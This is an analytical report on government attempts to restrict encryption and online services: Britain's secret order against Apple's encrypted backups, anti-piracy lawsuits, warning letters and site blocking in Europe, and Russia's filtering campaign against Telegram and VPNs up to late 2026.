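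American officials objected because the reported order covered Americans' data. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review. President Trump compared the British demand to "something that you hear about with China". Britain had reason to take the objections seriously, because an agreement with the United States lets British police request data directly from American companies, provided they do not target Americans. On 19 August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data.

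The Financial Times reported on 1 October that the Home Office had issued another order in September, believed to cover only British users. American pressure seems to have narrowed the order without ending it. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first claim because of a "change of circumstances", and Apple brought a second one in July 2026. Keenan and Basri infer that the government had either withdrawn and reissued the notice or changed it substantially.

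Throughout this time the government would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. In February 2026 Britain's information regulator, the ICO, upheld the Home Office's refusal to answer a freedom-of-information request on the subject (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice-president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

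On 19 November 2026 three judges of the tribunal, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), confirmed that Apple had received a notice. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), they inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind newspaper reports of the order, and found that hostile states and criminals would learn little from official confirmation. Keenan and Basri write that this was the first time a British court had confirmed such an order against the government's wishes.

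The content of the notice remains secret, and the judges have not yet considered whether it is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the Act does not let ministers regulate which security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with the right to privacy more than necessary. If the first argument fails, a minister could in principle stop a company from introducing stronger encryption in Britain, even if the company had never been able to read the data.

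### When a provider withdraws

A company that receives such an order can comply, fight it or withdraw the service. Australian agencies have relied on companies that complied voluntarily. WhatsApp refused to comply in Brazil and continued to operate there because higher courts protected its users. Telegram kept working in Russia despite a ban in 2018. In Britain, where Apple has tens of millions of customers, the company withdrew one feature rather than leave, and also went to court.

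A threat to withdraw a service can be enough to make a government hold back. In 2023 WhatsApp and Signal, another encrypted messaging app, said they would rather leave Britain than weaken their encryption to comply with a proposed online safety law. Parliament passed the law with a power to require scanning of private messages, but the government accepted that the regulator could use it only once suitable technology existed. Ministers would have had to explain the loss of a messaging app to millions of voters, while far fewer people would have noticed the loss of an optional backup setting.

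Martin judges that Apple in effect complied with the first notice by withdrawing the feature. That is mostly right for new customers, whose backups Apple can still decrypt for the police. But Apple cannot remotely turn off the protection for existing users. It has told them they will eventually have to turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts, but had set no deadline by 19 November 2026, 21 months after the withdrawal.

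British iPhone owners who want a backup that Apple cannot read can still make an encrypted one on a home computer, or use a smaller storage company that encrypts files before they leave the phone. Both take more effort, and most people keep their phone's default settings. Their data remains exposed if a criminal breaks into Apple's systems or a foreign court orders Apple to hand it over. A break-in to Apple's key stores may be unlikely, but it would affect a very large number of people.

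The order against Apple's Advanced Data Protection will probably yield less evidence than the police would get from an order against encryption that is on by default, such as WhatsApp's. Officials can reply that most criminals are also ordinary users. Martin reports that in 2018 technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued that criminals would not simply switch services if they learned that the police had a way in. The 1990s offer some support for this, since most people then used the encryption that came with their browser even though PGP was free. But customers had to turn on Advanced Data Protection and set up a recovery method, and Apple warned them that it could not restore their data if they lost access. People willing to do that are more likely than most to find a replacement.

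## File-sharing after Napster: lawsuits, warning letters and blocked sites

Copyright law already covered file-sharing when it began, so rights holders first went to court and later persuaded several governments to give them new powers. Since 1999 they have acted against software companies, websites, internet providers and individual users. Many users moved to another service each time, although some of the measures led people to pay for legal access.

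### From Napster to link sites

Napster, a program that an American student released in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. The songs stayed on users' machines, but the company's servers kept an index of who had which song. Record companies sued, and in February 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that Napster was probably liable because it knew that users were infringing copyright and could have removed songs from its index. Napster could not filter the index well enough to satisfy the trial judge and shut the network down that July.

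The next programs had no central index. On Gnutella, released in 2000, each computer passed a search to several others, which passed it on until it reached one that had the file. Grokster used some of its users' faster machines as temporary indexes. Two American courts found the makers of such programs not liable, partly because the makers could not control what people shared. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that a company is liable if it distributes a program with the aim of encouraging infringement. Grokster closed that November.

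BitTorrent, which appeared in 2001, had no search function, and its inventor did not promote it for piracy. To download a film, a user first needed a small file that identified the film's pieces and helped the program find people who had them. Websites listed these files. The best known, The Pirate Bay, held no films or music itself. In April 2009 a Swedish court convicted four men connected with it, but the site stayed online.

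As internet connections became faster, many people turned to websites that let them watch or download films directly. Most of these films were on cyberlockers, storage services where anyone can upload files, and link sites listed where to find them. Napster had run both the index and the software. By 2010, separate groups in different countries ran the indexes, wrote the software and stored the films, so a court order against one group left the others working.

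Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell from nearly $27 billion in 2000 to $15 billion in 2010, according to Danaher, Smith and colleagues' *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (2014). They write that nearly all academic studies find piracy reduces sales significantly, although economists disagree about how much of the fall is due to piracy.

### Sweden makes it easier to identify users

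Rights holders could also pursue individual users, whose file-sharing programs revealed their internet addresses. The American record industry began suing users in 2003 and had taken action against more than 30,000 people by the time it stopped in 2008. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. Danaher and colleagues cite research which found that the lawsuits reduced the amount of pirated music available, but that a substantial amount remained.

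A Swedish law that took effect on 1 April 2009 made such lawsuits easier by letting rights holders ask a court to make an internet provider name the customer behind an IP address. The law was known as IPRED, after the European directive it implemented. Swedish internet traffic immediately dropped from an average of 160 gigabits per second to about 100, according to Pingdom's *Swedish anti-piracy law, two weeks on*. Researchers and file-sharers were already predicting that the drop would be temporary.

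*Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which did not change their laws at that time. It found that the Swedish law reduced internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% over the first six months. Piracy must have fallen by more than 16%, because the traffic figure includes everything people do online. If file-sharing had made up half of all traffic, for example, about a third of file-sharing would have stopped. An earlier version of the study found no significant effect on cinema tickets or DVDs.

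Both effects almost disappeared after those six months, probably because few people faced consequences. Some internet providers, including Bahnhof, deleted the records that linked IP addresses to customers, and the first case under the law took until 2012 to get through the courts. File-sharers seem to have been deterred at first, then gone back to their old habits once they saw that the risk of being caught was small.

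### France's warning letters

France tried to show everyone who shared files that they risked punishment. A 2009 law created an agency called Hadopi, which received reports of infringement from rights holders and asked internet providers to identify the subscribers. The agency sent an email after the first report and a registered letter after the second. After a third report within a year, it could refer the case to prosecutors, and a court could impose a fine of up to €1,500 and suspend the subscriber's internet access for up to a month.

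The law Parliament first passed would have let the agency cut off people's internet access itself. In June 2009 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck that part down, and the amended law required a judge to decide. The agency sent its first warnings in September 2010.

Danaher and colleagues studied the law's effect on music sales in Apple's iTunes store from July 2008 to May 2011. They compared France with Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium, using figures from the four largest record companies. French sales followed the same trend as sales in the other countries until March 2009, then rose above it. After that month, French customers bought an average of 491,000 songs a week from these companies, about 22% more than the estimated 401,000 they would have bought without the law.

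The increase began 18 months before the agency sent any warnings, when newspapers were covering the debate in parliament. If the law caused it, publicity must have been enough to change people's behaviour. Something else could have raised French sales that spring, so the researchers also compared genres. Sales rose by 30% for rap and hip hop, which French people pirated most, by 17% for rock and pop, and by 7% for classical, folk, jazz and Christian music. This pattern would be expected if pirates had started to buy music, but the differences between genres were not statistically significant. Sales of Apple devices, another possible cause, had grown about as fast in France as in the other countries.

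The IFPI, the record companies' international trade body, paid Danaher to present the results and write a simpler version, though the team says it did the research independently. Danaher, Smith and Telang later wrote that others had interpreted the findings in ways far from what they had intended. The study offers little evidence on whether the law was worth its cost. The team estimated that iTunes revenue rose by €13.8 million a year, of which artists and record companies would receive about €9.7 million, while press reports put the agency's annual cost at about €12 million. But the estimate leaves out films, and CDs still made up about 80% of French music sales.

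In July 2013, the government issued a decree abolishing the power to disconnect people. A court had used it only once, ordering a 15-day suspension a month earlier. The warnings and fines continued. Hadopi became part of a larger regulator, Arcom, in 2022.

In *Les enjeux et les différents instruments de lutte contre le piratage* (2025), a report to the French parliament, the regulator Arcom says that 75% of the people it warns do not reoffend, and that the number of people using peer-to-peer programs illegally fell from 8.3 million in 2009 to 1.3 million in 2025. But the warnings cover only peer-to-peer sharing, so a subscriber who switches to an illegal streaming site counts as not reoffending. The share of French pirates who used peer-to-peer programs fell from 73% to 18% over those years, and 80% used illegal streaming or direct downloads in 2025. Much of the fall in peer-to-peer use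 therefore came from pirates switching methods, and faster connections would have caused some of it even without the warnings.

The chance of a fine was also small. Rights holders sent 2.3 million reports in 2024, and the regulator learned of 999 case outcomes that year, about half of them fines. In April 2026 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, found that the system broke European law. According to the court's *Protecting copyright from piracy*, internet providers did not have to store the data separately from other records, and the regulator could link a person to pirated works for a third time without a judge's approval. The regulator may still send the first two warnings if the data meet the legal conditions. EDRi's *Hadopi law (2009–2026)* (2026), written from the side of the campaigners who brought the case, calls an earlier European ruling in the case disappointing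 because it accepted some access to such data without independent review.

### Blocking one site, 19 sites and 53 sites

Governments and rights holders increasingly turned from users to internet providers. A court orders the providers to block a pirate site, which they usually do by refusing to look up the site's name. The site stays online, and its owners can copy it to a new name. Users can also get around the block by using a VPN or changing their settings so that another company looks up the name.

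British courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which had 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more video piracy sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) used data from a company that pays people to let it record the websites they visit. Because the blocks applied to almost everyone, there was no unaffected group for comparison, so the study tested whether heavy users of the blocked sites changed their behaviour more than people who had rarely used them.

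| | The Pirate Bay, May 2012 | 19 sites, November 2013 | 53 sites, November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to blocked sites | Down 80% to 95% | Down 80% to 90% | Down 88% |
| Visits to other pirate sites | Up on BitTorrent sites, no clear change on cyberlockers | Down on cyberlockers, no fall on BitTorrent sites | Down |
| Visits to VPN sites | Up | Up | No clear change |
| Visits to paid streaming sites | No lasting change | Up | Up |

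All three orders greatly reduced visits to the blocked sites, but only the two broader ones increased legal viewing. After those two, affected users visited paid streaming sites 7% to 12% more than they otherwise would have. In 2014 the increase was about 1% for each monthly visit a person had made to the blocked sites, or about 11% for someone who had made ten visits a month.

The researchers attribute this to friction. A pirate who loses one site can switch to another they already know, but someone who loses most of their usual sites has to find a new one, learn how it works and risk downloading malicious software. At that point a cheap legal service may be easier. Data on people's habits before the blocks support this. In 2012, one group of moderate users made about 13 visits a month each to The Pirate Bay and 54 to other pirate sites. A similar group in 2013 made 5.6 visits a month each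 to the sites that were about to be blocked and only 3.7 to others. After The Pirate Bay was blocked, its heaviest users increased their visits to other BitTorrent sites from 80 to 103 a month.

A broad block may also work by making people think the authorities have become stricter, and the study cannot fully separate this effect from that of making access harder.

The gains in legal viewing were small. In 2014, people who had visited the blocked sites 10 to 50 times a month made 22 fewer visits a month to other pirate sites after the block, and 0.5 more to paid sites. A visit to a paid site could last a whole evening, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Average visits to paid sites rose by 0.7 among people who had hardly used the blocked sites and by 2.2 among the 122 heaviest users, so the estimated effect may depend a lot on a small group. Visits to other pirate sites were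 already falling before the block, and the study makes no claim about how much of the later fall the block caused.

The study followed people for only three months after each block (Advanced Television, *Study*, 2020), so it could not show how long the effects lasted. This calls for caution, because the Swedish results would have looked like a lasting success after three months.

### Megaupload and kino.to

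Police can sometimes seize a pirate site's computers instead of blocking access to it. In January 2012 American authorities shut down Megaupload, a cyberlocker that held more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files, enough for millions of films. Danaher and colleagues summarise two studies of what followed. One found that film studios' digital revenue rose by 6.5% to 8.5%. The other found that cinema revenue rose for big films but fell for smaller ones, possibly because pirates had been recommending the smaller films to people who paid to see them.

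Germany's most popular link site, kino.to, had closed after police raids in June 2011. Pirates moved to other sites, new link sites appeared, and legal viewing did not increase. Closing Megaupload, a cyberlocker, probably disrupted piracy more, at least until pirates uploaded the missing files to its competitors. Megaupload stored the files itself, so thousands of links on other sites stopped working when it closed. Kino.to held only links to films stored elsewhere, and anyone could make a new list.

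Some British blocks worked even though they left every pirated file online, so removing the files was not necessary. In the Netherlands, blocking The Pirate Bay alone had no lasting effect on total piracy, which matches the British result for the same site.

### Cheap legal streaming

Legal alternatives improved over the same period. When Napster closed, someone who wanted one song usually had to buy a CD. Apple began selling single songs in 2003, and Spotify launched in several European countries in 2008 with a free version and a subscription to most popular music for about €10 a month. Recorded-music revenue passed $29 billion in 2024, more than two-thirds of it from streaming, according to the IFPI. After inflation, this was still well below the 2000 level.

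The growth of legal streaming makes the British blocks harder to compare. Netflix arrived in Britain only in January 2012, four months before the block of The Pirate Bay, so pirates had fewer cheap legal services then than in 2013 or 2014. The later blocks may have worked better partly for this reason. But Netflix's recent arrival does not explain why pirates in 2012 could so easily find other pirate sites.

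Visits to paid streaming sites also rose around the time of the 2014 blocks among people who had not used the blocked sites. The rise was about 14% in the statistical model and nearly 50% in the raw averages for people who had rarely or never used those sites. Ordinary growth in streaming was therefore at least as large as the effect of blocking 53 sites. The two probably reinforced each other, since people are more likely to start paying when piracy becomes harder if a convenient paid service is available.

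In France, the monthly audience of illegal sites and apps fell from 15 million in 2018 to 11.7 million in 2021 and 7.6 million in 2025, according to the regulator Arcom. Since 2022 Arcom has been able to extend court-ordered blocks to copies of a site without a new court case, and it credits this power for much of the later fall. But the audience was already shrinking by about 8% a year before then, and has shrunk by about 10% a year since, so the new power seems to have sped up an existing decline.

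The evidence is stronger for live sport. The audience for illegal live streams fell by 4% between 2018 and 2021, then by 70% over the next four years, after the regulator began blocking thousands of site names during competitions. In a 2024 survey, 15% of people who had encountered a block said they turned to a legal service, and 37% said they stopped watching illegally.

Many French viewers now use illegal IPTV services, which send thousands of television channels over the internet for a small subscription. About 11% of internet users say they have used one, and two-thirds of them started within the previous three years. The audience figures miss people who watch on a television, so they exaggerate the fall in piracy. Including IPTV, about a quarter of French internet users still watched, read or listened to something illegally in 2025.

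IPTV customers are willing to pay something, but the rights to films and sport are split among several services, so a football fan may need more than one expensive subscription. A cheaper legal offer can attract some of these customers. A month after its launch in 2025, the French football league's own service, Ligue 1+, had more than a million subscribers, although some of them had presumably paid another broadcaster before.

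### Piracy Shield and wrongly blocked sites

A court order that takes weeks is of little use against an illegal stream of a football match. In February 2024 Italy began using Piracy Shield, a system through which rights holders report pirate streams and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. Neither the regulator, AGCOM, nor the providers check the reports before the streams are blocked.

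Rights holders can ask for a block on a site's name or on its IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Blocking an IP address is riskier, because one machine can host many unrelated websites. APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) explains that hosting companies also reuse addresses. A site that takes over a pirate's old address may therefore be unreachable from Italy.

In the first weeks of Italy's blocking system, a block on one address belonging to Cloudflare, an American company that delivers other firms' web pages, cut Italians off from more than 40,000 websites, according to *90th Minute* by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues. That October a rights holder reported an address that Google Drive and YouTube depend on, and both services failed in Italy for several hours. Parliament had just introduced a way for owners of blocked addresses to get a block lifted, but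 AGCOM did not publish a list of those addresses, so many owners could not easily find out that they were blocked.

Sommese and colleagues used a leaked list of 10,918 blocked IP addresses, which they checked against two official or industry lookup tools. Of these addresses, 98.6% were still blocked in June 2025. According to slides on the study from a meeting of the IETF, a body that develops internet standards, the system had accidentally blocked 7,114 site names. The researchers could connect to only 1,931 of these, and they classified 510 as legitimate sites unrelated to streaming. That is the safest figure for the continuing harm, though it leaves out sites they could not see and short-lived failures like Google's.

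Pirates could avoid many of the blocks by renting new addresses. One hosting company accounted for more than 9% of blocked addresses, which suggests that its streamers were moving from one address to the next. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* describes a University of Padua study suggesting that the system may still have had some effect. The news site also remarks that officials measure success by the number of blocks, although a constant need for new blocks could equally be a sign of failure.

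A survey for FAPAV, an Italian anti-piracy federation, found that 20 million people, or 37% of the population, pirated films, programmes or sport in 2025. This was 4% fewer than in 2024 and 7% fewer than in 2023, the year before Piracy Shield began, according to Pekic (2026), in *Italy*. In France, where the regulator checked sites before asking for blocks, the measured audience of illegal sites fell by about 14% between 2023 and 2025. These figures cannot establish which system works better, because the French one counts visitors while the Italian one relies on self-reporting. However, they provide no evidence that skipping the checks reduced piracy faster.

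Spain limits its football blocks to the time of the matches, but they affect many more sites. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* tested 9.2 million site names between January and June 2026 and found that at least 554,000 were wholly or partly unreachable at some point. About 90% of them used Cloudflare. In a typical hour of football, blocks on 4 to 20 IP addresses affected more than 400,000 names. Sites affected during the season included those of the Australian Senate and several branches of Amnesty International.

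Both countries have extended their orders to companies that help users get around blocks. In February 2026, a Spanish court ordered two VPN firms to block 16 sites. Italian law now covers VPN firms and the services that look up site names, wherever they are based. AGCOM fined Cloudflare €14 million over Piracy Shield. An Italian court upheld the fine in July 2026, and Cloudflare said it would appeal, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*.

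## Russia's campaign against Telegram and VPNs

When Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, it also cut off unrelated websites, because many sites share one address. The same thing happened on a smaller scale when Italy and Spain blocked football streams. Russia's ban failed, and the government lifted it after two years. The government then made internet providers install filtering equipment, which it has used since 2025 against Telegram and the VPNs that people use to reach it. Telegram's daily audience has roughly halved this time, but there is no good evidence that VPN use has fallen.

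### The ban of 2018 to 2020

In 2017 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, demanded that Telegram hand over the means to decrypt some users' messages in a terrorism investigation. Telegram, whose founder, Pavel Durov, had left Russia in 2014, refused. On 13 April 2018 a Moscow court authorised the internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, to block the app.

Roskomnadzor told internet providers to block the IP addresses of Telegram's servers. Telegram moved to addresses it rented from Amazon and Google, and its app switched to them automatically. The regulator then blocked whole ranges of those companies' addresses, more than 18 million within about a week, nearly all of them unrelated to Telegram. Online shops, a language school and the calling app Viber reported faults, while Telegram mostly kept working. Thousands of people attended a rally in Moscow against the block.

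In June 2020 Durov wrote that the number of Telegram users in Russia had doubled since 2018, to at least 30 million. Telegram's worldwide audience also doubled over those two years, from 200 million to 400 million, so the ban probably did little to speed or slow Telegram's growth in Russia, though some people take the Russian figure as proof that the ban advertised the app.

Roskomnadzor lifted the ban on 18 June 2020 with the agreement of the prosecutor general's office. It said Durov had shown he was willing to act against terrorism and extremism, but did not say Telegram had handed over the encryption keys it had originally demanded. By then state bodies were using Telegram themselves. When two members of parliament proposed ending the ban that April, they pointed to the official channels publishing coronavirus news there.

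### Filtering inside the providers' networks

The government was already preparing a better method. A law passed in May 2019 required every telecoms operator to install equipment in its network that Roskomnadzor would control, known by the Russian abbreviation TSPU, or "technical means of countering threats". Meduza (2026), a Russian news site that publishes from abroad, describes the law as a response to the failure of 2018. Operators installed most of the equipment between 2020 and 2023, according to *The Second War with Telegram*, an analysis by Re: Russia, a website that covers Russian politics.

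The new equipment identifies and blocks particular kinds of traffic instead of whole addresses. Encryption hides the content of a message, but an outsider can still see the size and order of the data packets and how an app sets up its connection. Messaging apps, VPNs and web browsers tend to produce different patterns, so the equipment can block one of them without stopping other traffic to the same address. Roskomnadzor can change what the equipment blocks without a court order, and these blocks do not appear in any public register.

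The equipment can also slow a service until people give up on it. Roskomnadzor slowed YouTube in 2024, restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025, and began to degrade the rest of WhatsApp that November. On 10 February 2026 it confirmed that it was slowing Telegram, which it accused of breaking Russian rules on personal data and fraud. By late March only about one in four attempts to connect to Telegram succeeded. *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, puts the success rate for users without a VPN at 5% in the first ten days of April.

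The method still has weaknesses. A VPN can make its traffic look like ordinary web browsing, and a filter strict enough to catch it may also block banks and company networks that use similar encryption. The equipment also sometimes lets all traffic through when it is overloaded, so blocked services such as WhatsApp briefly work again. Re: Russia reports that the equipment's capacity was 382 terabits per second in 2025, and that by mid-March 2026 industry sources said this was no longer enough. The government plans to expand it to 954 terabits per second by 2030.

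### Rules on VPNs

Russian law does not forbid people to use Telegram or a VPN. Officials have repeatedly said they do not plan a full VPN ban, but they have suggested allowing only FSB-licensed VPNs that comply with the government's blocks. The restrictions so far apply mainly to companies rather than individual users.

| Date | Measure | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | VPN services must block banned sites for Russian users, or Roskomnadzor can have the services themselves blocked. | VPN firms and internet providers |
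| March 2018 | When a site is blocked, the notice that customers see may not explain how to get around the block. | Internet providers |
| July 2024 | Apple removes about 25 VPN apps from its Russian store at Roskomnadzor's request. | App store |
| September 2025 | Companies that advertise VPNs face fines of up to 500,000 rubles (about $6,150). | Advertisers |
| April 2026 | Large Russian websites start to refuse visitors who have a VPN switched on. | Websites |
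| Summer 2026 | Russian hosting firms may no longer serve VPNs that bypass blocks. | Hosting firms |

The 2017 rule exempted state bodies and companies that needed VPNs for their own operations. Many foreign VPN firms had no reason to help with Russian censorship, so the rule mainly gave Roskomnadzor grounds to block them. Roskomnadzor had restricted more than 400 VPN services by mid-January 2026, according to the Moscow Times article *As Kremlin Cuts Off the Internet, VPNs Become a Way of Life*, and 469 by the end of February, according to Re: Russia. These totals are a poor measure of how many people lost access, because developers keep launching new services.

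Apple removed several more VPN apps in the spring of 2026. The authorities also stopped Russians from adding money to their Apple accounts from their mobile phone balances, which had been one of the main ways to pay since Visa and Mastercard suspended operations in Russia in 2022. The Western sanctions behind such withdrawals help the Kremlin by making it hard for Russians to pay foreign VPN firms. But Android users could still get many VPN apps and pay in other ways.

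In late March the digital development minister told the heads of Russia's largest platforms to turn away VPN users by 15 April. Companies that refused could lose tax breaks for IT firms and their place on the "white list" of sites that stay available when the authorities shut down mobile internet. By mid-April more than 20 sites had complied, including the state services portal, the bank Sberbank and the online shop Ozon. VPN users have to switch the VPN off to buy something and on again to read their messages, many times a day.

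The ministry also asked mobile operators to charge for heavy use of foreign data. Customers would have paid 150 rubles (about $1.80) for each gigabyte above 15 a month. Nearly all of a VPN user's traffic counts as foreign, even to Russian sites, because it passes through a server abroad.

### How many Russians use VPNs

In surveys by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, 23% of respondents said they used VPNs in early 2022, about 25% in 2024 and 36% at the start of 2025. Re: Russia attributes the jump to the slowing of YouTube. The figure was again 36% in March 2026, although Roskomnadzor had been slowing Telegram for weeks.

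Other estimates are higher. OSW estimated at least 40% in April. Re: Russia adjusts the survey results to 45% or more of adults because people may not admit to using a VPN during an official campaign against them. The Moscow Times cites an estimate of 37.6% of internet users, which would be a smaller share of the whole population. Nobody has a direct count. Alexei Kozlyuk of the VPN Guild, an industry association, told the newspaper that Roskomnadzor doesn't have one either, since it could block VPN connections effectively if it could see them all.

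Downloads appear to show a much faster rise. Russians downloaded VPN apps from Google's store 9.2 million times in March 2026, 14 times as many as a year earlier, according to Meduza's *Kommersant reports Russian users downloaded VPN apps 9.2 million times in March* (2026). The figure comes from the analytics firm Digital Budget. Reuters' *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026) gives the same number for only the five most popular services. Neither count includes downloads from Apple's store.

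Most of these downloads cannot have come from new users. There were 35.7 million in the year to March 2026, and Russia has roughly 115 million adults. If each had added one adult user, VPN use would have risen by about 30 percentage points, but Levada found no rise. People were mostly replacing VPNs that had stopped working or installing spares. One marketer in the Far East told The Moscow Times that she finds a new service about every six months, when her old one gets blocked.

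By the summer, the blocks had persuaded few people to stop using VPNs. In a survey by the research firm MAR Consult, published in CNews' *MAR Consult* (2026), only 10% of respondents said they would give them up.

### Telegram's audience and the rise of MAX

The government's earlier blocks had helped Telegram grow. After it blocked Instagram in March 2022, many users and much of the Russian media moved to Telegram. The table shows the share of Russians aged 12 and over who used Telegram on an average day. The figures up to February 2026 are from the audience research firm Mediascope, as reported by Re: Russia, and the last is from the advertising analytics firm CloudBuying.

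| Date | Daily users of Telegram |
|---|---|
| Before the Instagram block, early 2022 | 23% |
| Just after it | 33% |
| End of 2023 | 47% |
| End of 2024 | 52% |
| End of 2025 | 60% |
| February 2026 | 65% |
| Mid-2026 | 28.7% |

The best-known early figure on the new campaign is weak evidence that it was failing. OSW, using Mediascope's data, reported that Telegram's monthly audience fell only about 1.5% from the previous quarter in the first quarter of 2026, to over 94 million. That quarter ended before the almost complete block in April. The monthly count also includes anyone who opened the app once, so it would barely change if people switched from daily to weekly use.

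Later data show a large fall in Telegram use. Российская газета's *Две трети рекламодателей сохранят приоритет Telegram до конца года* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, reported CloudBuying's finding that the monthly audience fell by 17% in a year, from 90.8 million to 75.7 million, and daily reach fell from 55.3% to 28.7%. If about 122 million Russians are 12 or older, the average monthly user went from opening Telegram on about 22 days a month to about 14. The government has an interest in showing that people are leaving Telegram, but other sources also report large declines. BFM.ru's *Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord — растут* (2026), an article on a business news site, reported that daily reach fell by half between January and May. Левада-Центр's *Основные источники информации и доверие им в июле 2026 года* (2026), a Levada Center poll,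 found that 13% of Russians got news from Telegram channels in July, down from 28% in February.

The people who left Telegram were disproportionately readers of pro-government channels. Novaya Gazeta, an independent newspaper, calculated that these channels lost about 40% of their views in the second half of March, while opposition channels lost 17%. Opposition readers were more likely to have a VPN already. The block therefore weakened one of the government's own ways of reaching the public, at least until pro-government readers found the same channels elsewhere.

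The government wanted users to move to MAX, a messaging app owned by the technology company VK. Since September 2025, sellers have had to install MAX on new phones sold in Russia. Critics warn that the state could use it to track people, which VK denies. Some Russians keep it on a second phone for this reason, including an interior designer who told Reuters that she uses it only to check messages from clients.

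In April, OSW and Re: Russia both described MAX as a failure with the public, although Mediascope already put its daily reach at 50% of the population. By June, MAX had passed Telegram in monthly reach, with 86.2 million users (Проскура, 2026, *Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России*). OSW and Re: Russia underestimated how many people would use the app, though they may still be right about how people feel about it.

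Official claims about MAX's audience exceed the measurements. In October Oleg Matveychev, a member of parliament, said that MAX had 140 million registered users and 90 million daily ones (Говорит Москва's *В Госдуме констатировали «неуклонное падение» рейтингов Telegram* (2026)). The daily figure would mean that more people open MAX every day than opened it in all of June. Registrations are an even weaker guide to use, since 140 million is close to Russia's entire population of about 146 million, including small children.

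MAX did not fully replace Telegram. Two-thirds of advertisers surveyed by Yandex, Russia's largest search company, said Telegram would remain their priority for influencer marketing until the end of 2026. Foreign rivals gained few users. Turkey's BiP, South Korea's KakaoTalk and China's WeChat together had about 3.3 million Russian users in March, even after growing by 60% in a month.

Filtering works better than it did in 2018, but that is probably not the only reason Telegram lost so many users. In 2018 WhatsApp was available, and most people did not need a VPN for anything else. In 2026 Roskomnadzor blocked both apps while the state promoted a third that took no effort to use, and Russian sites blocked visitors who had a VPN switched on. Similarly, when British courts ordered pirate sites blocked, blocking many at once moved some users to legal services, but blocking only one did not.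 The Russian data do not separate the effects of the different measures.

VPNs also undid some of the earlier blocks. Daily use of Instagram and Discord rose between January and May 2026 even though Russia blocks both, according to BFM.ru. Someone who installs a VPN to reach Telegram can use it to open other blocked apps. Re: Russia describes a similar pattern in Iran.

### Costs and protests

On 3 April 2026 the apps of five large Russian banks stopped working, and turnstiles in the Moscow metro stopped taking bank cards, so staff let passengers through free. Durov blamed the VPN blocks, as did Fedor Muzalevsky of the consultancy RTM Group. Natalya Kaspersky, a co-founder of the security company Kaspersky Lab and a supporter of the Kremlin, said that Roskomnadzor had brought down half the country's services, but withdrew the claim after talking to the regulator's head. According to a popular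 Telegram channel cited by Re: Russia, Roskomnadzor told Russian media to delete reports linking the failure to its blocks. The timing makes the link plausible, but no one has published technical proof.

Experts told the newspaper Kommersant that the order to refuse VPN users was supposed to reduce the number of people with VPNs, but that people were using online shops less instead. One source said that sales were already falling. In a survey by the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs, 85% of companies called the effects of internet restrictions "critical" or "significant". Those restrictions include mobile internet shutdowns as well as measures against VPNs. Since May 2025, authorities in 83 regions have shut down mobile internet at least once, usually citing the danger of Ukrainian drones.

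The army was affected as well. Pro-war bloggers complained that soldiers used Telegram to coordinate and share experience, and had no good substitute.

Activists planned protests in at least 28 cities for 29 March, but officials authorised none. Several dozen people, mostly teenagers, gathered in Moscow, and police detained 17. The much larger rally of 2018 had official permission and took place before wartime restrictions on protest, so the small turnout does not mean that Russians minded less. President Vladimir Putin's approval rating in polls by the state-owned VTsIOM fell from 75.1% early in the year to 65.6% in April, then recovered to nearly 67% by June, according to Reuters. Rising prices, higher taxes and fatigue with the war probably contributed to the fall too.

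The government did not withdraw any major restriction in response, but by October it still had not introduced the planned charge for foreign data. The parliamentary election in September may have been a reason to wait, although the ministry did not say so.

In an August Levada poll, 63% of respondents reported trouble with messaging apps in the past month, down 11 percentage points from March, and 20% said the problems made their lives seriously harder (Левада-Центр's *Проблемы с мобильным интернетом, блокировка мессенджеров, нехватка бензина* (2026)). Some of the improvement probably came from people moving to MAX or getting used to a VPN, since Telegram remained blocked.

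### The autumn of 2026

Meanwhile, Roskomnadzor blocked more than 20 popular VPNs in August, according to TechRadar's *'The largest in history:' Russia blocks over 20 popular VPNs*. After the September election, ten services reported tighter restrictions within a week, and one had to replace eight servers in five days. Kozlyuk saw this as a continuation of the August campaign and said some services had noticed no change, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026).

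The blocks then began to reach the private servers that some people rent to run their own VPNs. On 5 November one administrator lost 19 addresses in a minute, and others reported that new addresses stopped working after about three minutes. Another administrator's first server had lasted more than a year, the next two about 40 days each, and the latest four days.

These accounts come from *Одна минута на 19 IP-адресов. Администраторы VPN рассказали, как ускорились блокировки* (Antipov, 2026), which summarises an analysis of about 1.3 million messages that VPN administrators posted over 15 months. The messages come from one professional community and cannot show how many Russians lost access. The analysis included no network measurements, and its method for sorting messages was not tested separately. Complaints can also have causes other than blocking. They were most concentrated on 15 August,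 when administrators blamed a suspected cooling failure at a foreign data centre. Many servers worked again on 7 November, but the blocks returned a day later.

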